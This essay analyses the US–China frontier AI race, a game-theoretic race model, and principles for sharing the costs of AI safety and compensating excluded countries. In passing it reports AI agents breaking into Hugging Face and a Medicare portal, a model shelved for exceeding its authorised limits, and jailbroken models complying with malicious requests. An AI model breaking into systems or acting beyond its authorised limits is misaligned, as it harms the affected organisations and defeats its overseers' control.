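Anthropic offers two kinds of reason for thinking a Chinese lead would be worse. The first is what the Chinese government might do with AI. The government already uses AI to censor speech and monitor ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and Anthropic says its armed forces have used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These are serious concerns, but repression inside one country isn't a global catastrophe. To support the premise, Anthropic needs to show that a Chinese lead would make war or worldwide repression more likely. Bauschard thinks this is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still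 control it.

The other reason is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so users can remove any safeguards.

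Anthropic competes with these companies and CAISI belongs to the American government, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and other testers could check it. However, these figures concern misuse, and the best-known cases of lost control in 2026 involved American systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. This may be because American agents are more capable or American companies are more willing to report what went wrong, so these cases don't show that Chinese developers are more careful.

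Chinese regulation is hard to rank against American regulation. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that most new AI models for the public in China have to pass government tests before release, whereas Trump says the United States needs no new rules specific to AI. But the Chinese tests mainly look for politically sensitive answers and threats to social stability. Chan says that Chinese officials worry less about losing control of AI, partly because they believe this is still a long way off. The Chinese government is thus in a good position to hold back a dangerous model, but it might not recognise the danger in time.

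### What a race model predicts

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

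Each team also has a level of *enmity* towards its rivals. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself. At 1, it regards a rival building safe AI as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader can then choose a safety level of

safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake.

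For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team could win by reducing its safety to just below 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of building safe AI. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of safe AI, but it values that outcome half as much as building safe AI itself. The two options are equally good for it, so it has no reason to cut corners further.

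| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

The model supports one of Anthropic's main arguments, that a close race discourages precautions and a large lead allows more of them. But in the model it doesn't matter which team leads, so a large Chinese lead would be as safe as an American one. Halving the enmity also helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and this doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

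Trump seemed to express very high enmity when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", because that treats coming second as a total loss. Anthropic's plan would increase the American lead by restricting China's access to chips, without requiring American companies to go faster. But the state-run *Global Times* called a similar proposal by Amodei a "Cold War playbook", The New Indian Express reports. Chan says Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap.

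We can't learn from the model whether the lead or the hostility has grown more. It covers a single race that one team wins outright. It also leaves out copying and fixes each team's capability at the start, whereas real countries compete by investing more. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, it shows that someone who defends an American lead has to consider how China will react to it, as well as how careful American companies are.

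### How the leaders have used their lead

A lead makes the world safer mainly if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead can spend six months testing a model before release without falling behind. If it releases the model immediately, it keeps its lead, but the model doesn't get the extra testing.

Anthropic has used some of its lead in this way. In April 2026 it released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs with the model's help that month than in all of 2025. If a less careful company had built such a model first, attackers might have found the same bugs before anyone fixed them.

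OpenAI has held back too. In August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved a model planned for October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Both decisions probably cost the company money, but it made them on its own authority and can reverse them the same way.

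Amodei has proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to slow down. But Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) points out that the size of the lead therefore limits how long American companies can wait. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind on average. If so, the lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei would like for safety research.

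The American government has promised much less. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause". Later that month Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. So far, the evidence that anyone is using the lead to work on safety mostly concerns particular companies. This evidence gives the United States a weaker defence than it gives Anthropic, because a different company could take the lead next year and release whatever it liked.

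### When a country's share becomes negative

In the earlier two-country example, the risk was 5% with A alone, 12% with B alone and 20% with both. To test the stewardship claim, suppose instead that B is so reckless that the risk with B alone would be 30%. The risk with both is still 20%, because A's presence keeps B's systems from dominating and A develops defences that everyone can use.

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
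|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B first, then A | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | −2.5 | 22.5 | 20 |

When A joins after B, the risk falls by 10 points. A's Shapley share is therefore −2.5 points and B's is 22.5. If the two countries split the cost of the $20 billion safety programme by these shares, B would pay $22.5 billion and A would receive $2.5 billion.

More generally, if the risk with B alone is *b* percent, A's share is

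½ × [5 + (20 − *b*)] = (25 − *b*) ÷ 2.

A's participation makes the world safer once *b* is above 20, the risk with both in the race, but A's share becomes negative only once *b* is above 25. If *b* is 22, for instance, A's participation removes 2 points of risk, yet its share is still 1.5 points because the method also counts the 5 points A would create alone. A could therefore be right that the world is safer with it in the race and still bear part of the responsibility.

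The 20% figure already includes the danger from racing. If A's efforts to stay ahead intensified the race enough to raise the risk with both above 30%, A would be making the world more dangerous, no matter how reckless B was.

Nobody can observe *b*, because B has never developed frontier AI in a world without A. If A's officials put it at 30%, A should receive $2.5 billion, but if B's officials put it at 12%, A should pay $6.5 billion. B's officials could also make the argument in reverse, saying that B alone would create a risk of 5% and A alone 30%, which would make B's share −2.5 points. Each government would then claim that the other owed it $22.5 billion.

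### Taking the job so that someone worse doesn't

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will do the research much more enthusiastically.

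If only the results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks he can reasonably refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not just for what we could have prevented others from doing. Amodei faced a choice of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking himself "whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it matters who builds it.

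Williams's objection has less force for governments. George can refuse in order to live by his own principles, but a government is supposed to protect people. If its refusal to develop AI let a far more dangerous state take the lead, its people would find little comfort in knowing that it had not participated.

But the colleague's argument for George taking the job depends on his working less enthusiastically than the other chemist. If he develops the weapons faster than his rival would have, the argument no longer supports him. Likewise, a government can't justify its lead on safety grounds while promising not to restrain its companies.

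Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each can say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but all the villagers go hungry. Similarly, each frontier developer could truthfully say that the race would continue without it, but together they would still be responsible for it.

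A good justification doesn't always remove a duty to pay. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a ship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court agreed that this was sensible but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. A state that was right to develop frontier AI might similarly owe something to the people it endangered. The comparison is weaker if the stewardship claim is completely true, because America's decision to develop frontier AI would then make the people of Belize safer, whereas the crew's decision left the dock's owner worse off.

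### The coal that another mine would supply

Coal companies use a version of the same defence. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine near Gloucester, New South Wales, to supply coal for steelmaking. It argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would buy their coal from another mine and emissions would be the same. Lawyers call this the market-substitution argument.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), Justice Brian Preston rejected the argument that other mines would supply the coal if this one were refused. He found no certainty that they would. He also thought the argument illogical, because an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable just because a hypothetical project might cause it too. He refused permission for the mine, though its effects on the landscape and the local community were also important reasons. Queensland's Court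 of Appeal, however, had let a similar argument stand in 2016, in a case about a different coal mine.

Economists would usually expect partial substitution. If a mine that would have produced 10 million tonnes a year never opens, coal becomes slightly more expensive. Other mines might then produce 6 million tonnes more, while customers use 4 million tonnes less. Opening the mine would therefore increase emissions, but by less than its output suggests.

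Preston's reasoning doesn't fully answer the stewardship claim, because Gloucester Resources said that another mine would do the same harm, whereas frontier states say that another leader would do more. Chinese companies already have models close to the frontier, so another leader is a real possibility. A closer parallel is Malcolm Turnbull's argument in 2015, when he was Australia's prime minister, that ending Australia's coal exports might even increase emissions because other countries' coal was generally dirtier. Researchers can check part of his claim by burning samples of each country's coal and measuring the carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable test for how dangerous the world would be under a different AI leader.

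### Who decides which leader is safer

The American and Chinese governments each describe the other as the danger. Two American politicians cast the United States as a "superhero" and China as a "supervillain" (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Chen Yixin, who runs China's main spy agency, warned in September 2026 that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack China's critical infrastructure (The New Indian Express). He has a point, since Anthropic itself says that a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have threatened American infrastructure.

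Companies also have a financial interest in the answer. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. This doesn't make Amodei insincere or wrong, and he has named AI companies as a major source of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But his view that his company should be among the leaders deserves caution, for the same reason that courts don't let even honest judges decide cases in which they have a financial stake.

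Countries that aren't in the race have less reason to favour either side, but they know much less about what happens inside the laboratories. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators employee-like access, which could help if they reported to other governments as well as to their hosts. Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua. Kratsios's position makes outside scrutiny harder, because he wants other countries to accept that the United States is leading safely but opposes any global body that could check.

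### What would support the claim

The stewardship claim is a stronger justification for continuing to develop frontier AI than for having started. If the United States alone stopped tomorrow, the most capable models would soon be Chinese, many of them with published weights and, on present evidence, safeguards that are far easier to get around. That could well be more dangerous than the present situation, whatever the motives of the people who say so. An official who allowed American companies to continue for this reason, and made them use their lead for testing and defence, would have a serious justification.

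But this only shows that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, and there are other possibilities. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint public-private project. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by a company or a single state. He would also let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their safety rules. If an arrangement like this is achievable, a state can't justify leading alone merely by being safer than its worst rival.

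Several kinds of evidence would make the claim more convincing. Testers from countries outside the race could compare American and Chinese models, including how often they exceed their instructions. Companies could publish how long they delayed each model's release and what they fixed in that time. Researchers could study whether Chinese developers sped up after major American releases, which would help show how much leading intensifies the race.

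The best evidence would come from an offer to slow down. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A Chinese account linked to state media replied that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. If the American government proposed a specific limit and accepted inspections of its own laboratories, and China then refused, it would have a much better case that it had to stay ahead.

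## Who should bear the costs of reducing the risk

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits and inspections, somebody would have to pay the inspectors. Governments can't divide the bill by each country's share of AI risk, because nobody can calculate the shares, and rough measures such as compute and investment produce very different estimates. But governments often divide costs without knowing exactly who caused a problem. How they should divide the costs of AI safety depends partly on what the money is for.

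### What there is to pay for

*Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin, 2019) distinguishes the costs of preventing climate change from the costs of its impacts. Since no AI catastrophe has happened, the costs of AI risk are so far almost all costs of prevention.

The most obvious cost is safety research and testing. If OpenAI spends $50 million checking that a new model stays within its limits, that is part of the cost of making the model, just as a filter is part of the cost of running a factory. This is the polluter-pays principle in its original, modest form, and countries don't need to negotiate over it. Henry Shue makes a similar point about emissions, arguing that someone who is doing damage should stop without first needing to know everyone else's fair share.

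Basic safety research is harder to charge to one company. A reliable way to tell when a model is concealing its aims would help every developer, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Governments could reasonably share this cost.

Countries that build no frontier AI also need protection from it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. The case for charging the contributors to the risk is strongest when the money would protect countries that had no part in building the models that endanger them.

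Finally, some countries lose access to AI because another state withholds it on safety grounds. This loss is easy to overlook because it involves no payment. It also raises a separate moral problem, since the state may be right to withhold the model.

### Three ways to divide one fund

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of principle matters. Three countries, X, Y and Z, want to create a $10 billion fund to protect hospitals and power grids in poor countries. X leads the world in AI. Y, its main rival, has less money. Z is rich and uses a lot of AI but builds little of it.

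Under the polluter-pays principle, each country pays according to how much of the risk it created. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, it pays according to how much it has gained from AI, and under the ability-to-pay principle, according to its resources. We assume that all three have been measured.

| Principle | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays (risk shares of 60, 30 and 10%) | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
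| Beneficiary pays (benefit shares of 50, 30 and 20%) | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Ability to pay (ability shares of 40, 20 and 40%) | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The choice matters most to Z, whose bill is four times as large under ability to pay as under polluter pays. Z's government could fairly complain that it is paying mainly for risk created by other countries' laboratories. X's government would prefer ability to pay, which saves it $2 billion.

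A country can lower its bill by becoming safer only under the polluter-pays principle. If X improved its security and halved the risk it creates, its share would fall from 60 parts in 100 to 30 parts in 70, and its bill from $6 billion to about $4.3 billion. Under ability to pay, it would owe $4 billion however careless it was. But because the fund is fixed, Y's bill would rise to about $4.3 billion, although Y had done nothing new. The countries could avoid this by charging a set price for each unit of risk and letting the fund shrink as the total risk fell.

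The beneficiary-pays principle is hard to justify for people who benefit from something they couldn't have prevented. A nurse in Z who uses a chatbot to write up her notes saves an hour a day, but she never asked anyone to build it. Many of AI's benefits also lie in the future, so anyone setting up a fund now would have to guess at them.

McLaughlin argues that ability to pay should be the main principle in climate policy, partly because it can stand in for historical responsibility, but that governments should depart from it where it produces unfair results. For the invented fund, this would mean starting with bills of $4 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, then reducing Z's because Z contributed so little to the danger.

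Whichever principle the three countries choose, X owes at least $4 billion, Y at least $2 billion and Z at least $1 billion. They could collect this $7 billion immediately, before agreeing on how to divide the other $3 billion.

### Whether the principles point to the same countries

Shue thinks that different principles for sharing the costs of climate change lead to largely the same answer about who should act, even if they lead to different answers about where each country's duty ends. On his account, the industrialised countries burned most of the fuel, became rich by doing so, and can therefore afford to pay. He criticises the American government for treating uncertainty about its final share as a reason to do little in the meantime.

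The United States is in the same position with AI. It contributes the most to the risk on every measure in use, its companies earn a great deal from the technology, and it has the largest economy. It has no good reason to wait for a formula that sets its exact share before paying something.

In other rich countries, ability to pay does not match responsibility for the risk. Germany and Japan can afford to contribute, but they became rich by making cars and machines, and they build very little frontier AI. In the climate case, German factories produced both the wealth and the emissions. AI is too new for the danger and the wealth to have developed together.

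China is the hardest case. Its government considers it a developing country, and the 1992 climate convention doesn't oblige it to pay for other countries' climate measures. Its income per person is only about a sixth of America's. But China has the world's second-largest economy, and it is already charged about 20% of the UN's regular budget, compared with 22% for the United States. The UN bases these charges mainly on national income, with a discount for countries with low income per person and a cap that limits the American bill.

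If China and the United States alone paid for a $10 billion fund, China would owe about $4.8 billion on the UN's scale. If they paid in proportion to the AI compute recently added on their territory, it would owe about $1.2 billion. Both principles imply that China should pay, but it would owe four times as much under the first. Chinese negotiators would presumably argue for the compute measure and American negotiators for the UN's scale, because each would lower their own country's share.

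The best excuse for China's emissions doesn't apply to AI. McLaughlin defends an exemption for subsistence emissions, and China had hundreds of millions of poor people when its emissions began to rise rapidly. Training frontier models isn't necessary for anyone's subsistence. However, Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so people elsewhere get much of the benefit. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, China may therefore have to bear less of the cost than its contribution to the risk would suggest.

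So Shue's claim holds in a weaker form. The principles all imply that the United States and China should both pay, which is enough to start a fund, but they imply very different shares for China and differ on whether countries like Germany owe much at all.

### Duties that don't depend on fault

Some philosophers think searching for the guilty party gets in the way of fixing the problem. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller argues that a person or state can acquire remedial responsibility through several kinds of connection to a bad situation, including causing it, being to blame for it, benefiting from it, being able to fix it, and belonging to the same community as the victims. If the connections point to different parties, we have to weigh them against one another.

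Miller's approach lets us separate who should act now from who should pay in the end. Suppose a man pushes a boy into a river and neither of them can swim, but a woman on the bank can. She should go in, because the boy would drown before anyone settled who was at fault. The man should then pay to replace the phone ruined in her pocket.

The same separation would help with AI. If an unidentified AI agent shut down a hospital in Belize, the country with the best response team should help at once, even if its own companies were not involved. It could recover the cost later if investigators traced the agent to a developer. Miller's approach is weakened by its lack of a formula for weighing the connections. A frontier state could emphasise the ability of others to help, while Belize could emphasise that state's part in causing the danger, and both arguments would be consistent with the theory.

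Iris Marion Young went further in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), where she discussed clothes made in sweatshops. The factory owner, the brand and the shopper may each follow ordinary rules, yet together they sustain terrible working conditions. Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, though this doesn't imply that they are to blame. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong their interest is in changing it, and how well they can organise with others.

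An account of responsibility that extends beyond developers suits AI better than one that considers only them. It would include Taiwan's chipmakers, the Japanese and Gulf investors in American data centres, and the businesses that buy the models, even if they had done nothing wrong. A chipmaker has unusual power because every leading developer depends on it, so it could make safety conditions part of its sales contracts even if it owed nobody damages.

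Under Young's account, the people in danger also have duties, because they have a strong interest in change. Belize might have a duty to join other small states in pressing for inspections. This duty seems fair only if it is light, because otherwise the victims would be doing the contributors' work.

Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to help change a process and does nothing for ten years, it seems right to blame her for those ten years, but Young wanted to keep looking forward. The objection is especially strong for AI, because governments have been promising to manage the risk since at least 2023, and a state can be blamed for neglecting a forward-looking duty once it has had enough time to act.

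### When a state withholds a model

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and the company switched off both models for everyone in response.

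Anthropic understood that the government was worried users might bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software flaws. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company thought the weakness too narrow to justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The suspension was brief, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says it confirmed European fears about depending on American AI.

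A longer suspension might cost other countries a lot. Would the United States owe them anything? The argument that it would goes like this:

1. The state helped to create a danger.
2. It now withholds a technology from other countries because of that danger.
3. Withholding it costs those countries something.
4. They did not create the danger.
5. Therefore, the state owes them compensation.

Suppose a farmer's pesticide has leaked into a stream that the whole valley drinks from. He fences off the stream, and his neighbours now have to buy water. It seems clear that he should pay for that water, even though he was right to put up the fence.

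One could reply that a justified restriction creates no duty to compensate the people it affects. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a customer a dangerous drug doesn't owe him compensation for the pain it would have relieved, because the customer had no right to the drug, however useful it might have been. An American official could add that foreigners had access to Fable 5 only because an American company built it.

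The farmer's neighbours have a better claim than the pharmacist's customer because they had clean water before the farmer spoiled it. So it matters what the excluded country had before anyone built frontier AI. Before then, Belize didn't have the economic growth that AI might bring, so in missing out on it Belize is like the customer. But Belize also didn't have to defend its power grid against AI-assisted attacks. If it now faces those attacks without the models that are best at finding the grid's weak points, it is like the neighbours. Say the restriction costs Belize $40 million in growth and $10 million in extra security spending. On this view, Belize has a strong claim to the $10 million but a weak one to the $40 million.

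The claim to lost growth is stronger in two situations. The first is when a state has encouraged foreigners to rely on its models. Mondaq warns that companies which had built Anthropic's models into their own systems could face interruptions, and a hospital that rebuilt its records system around a model and then lost access would lose more than the growth it hoped for. The second is when a state defends the risk by saying that everyone will benefit. Hansson's test implies that such a state can't then keep the benefits for itself.

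The reply also assumes that safety is the real reason for the restriction. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote "America First. Always" in defense of the June order, according to LBC. She was talking about national security, which can include safety, but foreign governments cannot check whether a model is too dangerous to share or just too useful to share.

Paying compensation might be wise even where nobody owes it. When Britain slaughtered millions of animals to stop foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, it paid the farmers. Farmers who expect payment have less reason to hide sick animals. Similarly, a country that expects to lose access to AI has a reason to build its own. According to Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies must choose between depending on foreign systems, which their hosts may withhold, and limiting their use of AI, which risks leaving them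 behind. It recommends that they pool their chips, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. This may be sensible for them, but it would add another developer to the race. The present frontier states might be better off guaranteeing access, or paying countries that lose it, than facing a new rival.

### The ozone fund

Governments have previously compensated poorer countries for obeying safety rules. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. India and China were about to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, and they didn't want to give up a cheap coolant to solve a problem that others had caused.

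In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries' *incremental costs*, the difference between what it costs to comply and what they would have spent anyway. If a factory could make refrigerators with CFCs for $2 million a year and without them for $3 million, the fund could cover the extra $1 million. The parties set the budget for the first three years at $160 million and agreed to raise it by up to $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

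The fund combined two of the principles. Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals per person received money, so past use partly decided whether a country paid or received. But the payers divided the bill using the UN's scale, which reflects ability to pay, so nobody had to calculate each country's share of the damage to the ozone layer. The rich countries also took care not to set a precedent, and the treaty states that the arrangement doesn't prejudge what governments do about other environmental problems.

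A similar fund for AI could pay the extra cost of using AI safely. Suppose a clinic in Belize can run an open model without safeguards for $10,000 a year, while a well-protected service would cost $60,000. The fund would pay the $50,000 difference. This avoids having to settle who caused what or put a price on lost growth.

The ozone case was easier in some ways. Chemical companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, so a country that complied could still have refrigerators. If a frontier state withholds its best model, there may be no safe substitute, and money won't give a bank in Belize the same ability to find flaws in its software. An AI fund would also have different payers and recipients. China received the most from the ozone fund, but it could hardly expect money from an AI fund while its companies build some of the world's most capable models.

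### What people have proposed for AI

Among existing proposals, Friedman's in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* comes closest to charging by contribution, though it applies to companies. Friedman suggests that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. If the damage came to $1 trillion and the company could pay $400 billion, three rivals with riskiness shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $300 billion, $180 billion and $120 billion.

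Friedman mainly wants to give companies a reason to watch one another. A company that would have to help pay for a disaster caused by a rival might share its safety methods or insist on inspections. Weil's proposal to charge companies for their own near misses depends on smaller accidents happening first, whereas companies would face the threat of a shared bill from the start.

Riskiness is hard to measure, so Friedman suggests estimating it from inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI products, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits calculates what banks must pay. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and revenue measures benefit or ability to pay. The formula would therefore combine all three principles, even though its result would be labelled riskiness. A rough insurance premium is better than none, so the formula might still be good enough.

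Friedman's plan would bind companies, not states. If only the United States adopted it, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai would pay nothing, and nobody in the scheme would have the right to inspect them. The money could also run out. Friedman mentions an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, probably more than all the frontier companies together could pay.

Governments have mostly said who is responsible without saying how much they should pay. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for holding developers liable and for sharing the benefits of AI as a way to slow the race.

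Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project behind *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. They propose a system centred on the UN, with lessons from the bodies that oversee nuclear energy, climate science, trade and health. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend dangerous research or limit the spread of a technology. Such measures would cost some countries far more than others, but the framework's four guiding questions, on safety, inclusion, coordination and political division, do not include how to divide those costs.

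In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to test their models before release and let outsiders evaluate them, governments to agree on standards and report serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new institution that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the first 22 signatories, which include neither the United States nor China. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

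Mandatory testing would in practice make developers pay for checking their own models, which is a modest form of the polluter-pays principle. The call, which isn't binding, also says that countries in every region should have access to people who can evaluate AI, but none of its three demands specifies who should pay for that access.

Money was a larger topic at the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. An interviewer asked the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). She also said that small states' ability to cut off a foreign model in an emergency had to be "a condition of the sale".

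Her answer clearly stated the polluter-pays principle, but it applies to harm that somebody has traced to a known company. The summit's appeal for money was based instead on who is able to help. It urged governments, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed pools of AI chips that the countries of a region could share. A foundation, for example, could give money to such a pool even though it hasn't endangered anyone.

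António Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the summit's closing statement contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors. If the United States and China split the $3 billion in proportion to their UN contributions, they would pay about $1.6 billion and $1.4 billion, both tiny amounts compared with what American companies spend on data centres.

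Voluntary funds have a poor record in climate policy. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 and missed the target. A separate UN fund for the victims of climate disasters had raised only $768 million by March 2025, according to *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History* (Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti, 2025).

### Whether raising the past helps a negotiation

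A campaigner for an AI fund has to decide whether to tell the frontier states that they caused the danger or just ask them to help. Jones thinks ignoring historical responsibility delayed action on climate change. Others worry that accusations make rich countries defensive. Banuri and colleagues tested this with 212 students at the University of East Anglia.

The experiment randomly assigned each student to play a rich or a poor country. Rich players earned 1,000 tokens for decoding ten words, and poor players earned 250 for decoding five. Everyone could then decode more words, at two tokens a word for the rich and one for the poor. The students didn't know that this extra work could cause problems later, just as early factory owners didn't know that burning coal would warm the planet.

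The students then bargained in groups of two rich and two poor players. A group that had earned more in bonuses than the session average faced a 90% chance of a disaster that would cost each member 200 tokens, a fifth of a rich player's first earnings and four-fifths of a poor player's. Members could chat for two minutes and pay tokens into a common fund to make the disaster less likely. The first 50 tokens reduced the chance to 80%, and no amount could reduce it below 10%. They played ten rounds, with new groups each time.

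In half of the experiment, the players did not know what had caused the disaster. In the other half, they learned that their own earlier work had triggered it. The table shows the average number of tokens each player paid.

| Players | Cause secret | Cause revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 96.1 | 122.2 |
| Poor | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| All | 73.6 | 79.7 |

When players knew the history, the rich paid about a quarter more and the poor about a quarter less. The total rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and the average risk of disaster hardly changed (43.5% when the cause was secret and 41.5% when it was revealed). The poor ended up better off and the rich worse off. The chats also became more hostile. Banuri and colleagues conclude that poor countries can bargain effectively by appealing to historical responsibility, without making cooperation collapse.

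The evidence for the rich players' increase is weaker than it appears in the table, because the increase is only marginally significant once the analysis accounts for each player making several decisions.

An earlier experiment by Reuben Kline and others, which Banuri and colleagues review, was less encouraging. Three players in each group could collect money for ten rounds, while the other three had to watch for the first five. All six then had to pay to prevent a disaster. These groups failed more often than groups in which similar inequality arose at random, and many of the late starters said they had paid less because the game was unfair. The players couldn't talk to one another, so perhaps resentment leads people to divide the payments differently only when they can discuss it.

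Both experiments differ from AI diplomacy in ways that could change the result. The East Anglian players hadn't known that their extra work was dangerous, whereas AI developers and their governments have known about the risk for years, which might make an accusation more effective. But an American negotiator can dispute that his country caused the risk and can leave the talks, while the players accepted the experimenters' account of what caused the disaster and the rich ones couldn't leave the group.
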